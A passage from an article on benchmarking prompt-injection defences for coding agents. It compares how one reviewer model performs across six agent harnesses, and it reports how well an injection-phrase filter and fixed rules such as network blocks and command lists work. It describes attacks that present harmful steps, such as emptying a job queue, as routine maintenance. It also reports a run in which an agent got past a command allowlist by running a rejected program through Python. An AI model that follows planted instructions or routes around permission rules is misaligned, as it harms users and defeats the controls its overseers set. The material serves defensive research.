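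The criticism applies to auto mode's filter but not to its monitor, which checks calls against the user's messages without reading the planted text. In RETA, by contrast, the agent that checks the call has read the planted text. He and colleagues did not compare RETA with plan-based systems such as CaMeL.

### The same reviewer in six harnesses

A reviewer's results also depend on the software around it. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agent *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its information, run its calls and decide which calls need permission. All six used the same agent model, GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks, with 2,500 runs in total.

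The attacks presented harmful steps as ordinary parts of the job. In one task, maintenance documents described emptying a job queue as a necessary repair step. Automated checks then examined what the agent had changed or sent, and separate checks tested whether it had done the user's work.

For two of the tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared running with no approval step to having another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer each harness's permission requests. Adding the reviewer reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 95.6% to 29.2%, but it also reduced the share of work checks passed from 95.4% to 77.1%. The reviewer was the same model with the same criteria everywhere, yet its results varied enormously:

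| Harness | Harmful outcomes, no review | Harmful outcomes, with reviewer | Work checks passed, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 96.7% | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| gptme | 100% | 45.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code | 100% | 43.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% | 3.3% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 86.7% | 1.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen Code | 90.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

The rates probably differ between harnesses because each one requests permission for different actions, and the reviewer can block only what it receives. The file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues got past auto mode for the same reason. Qwen Code and Copilot had low rates but lost a lot of useful work, while Gemini CLI stopped nearly all the harm and lost very little.

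The table doesn't rank the companies' own reviewers. In the Claude Code row, Qwen3.8-27B answered permission requests in place of auto mode, and the Codex row doesn't show Auto-review. The percentages also come from many repeats of a few cases, as in the Trajectory Labs test. Each figure for harmful outcomes covers 60 checks, made up of ten runs of each of six distinct outcomes.

The benchmark also gives some support to the argument about defences that look for attacks. One harness, gptme, has a filter that searches tool results for known injection phrases and adds a warning. Turning it on reduced harmful outcomes from 16 of 60 to 14 of 60, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructions that look like normal project steps contain few of the phrases the filter searches for.

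Fixed rules did better in most cases, though not always without a cost:

| Rule | Harmful outcomes, rule off → on | Work checks passed, rule off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Block listed commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Allow only listed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Restrict which files the agent may reach | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

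Blocking network access also stopped downloads that the user's task needed. Blocking listed commands slightly improved the work, mainly because one attack had spoiled the report the user wanted.

The results behind these averages also differ widely between harnesses. Restricting files stopped every harmful outcome in Codex CLI, but in Claude Code the rate of harmful outcomes stayed at 97.5%. In one run with a list of allowed commands, Qwen Code's harness rejected an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it through Python, which the list allowed. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the program.
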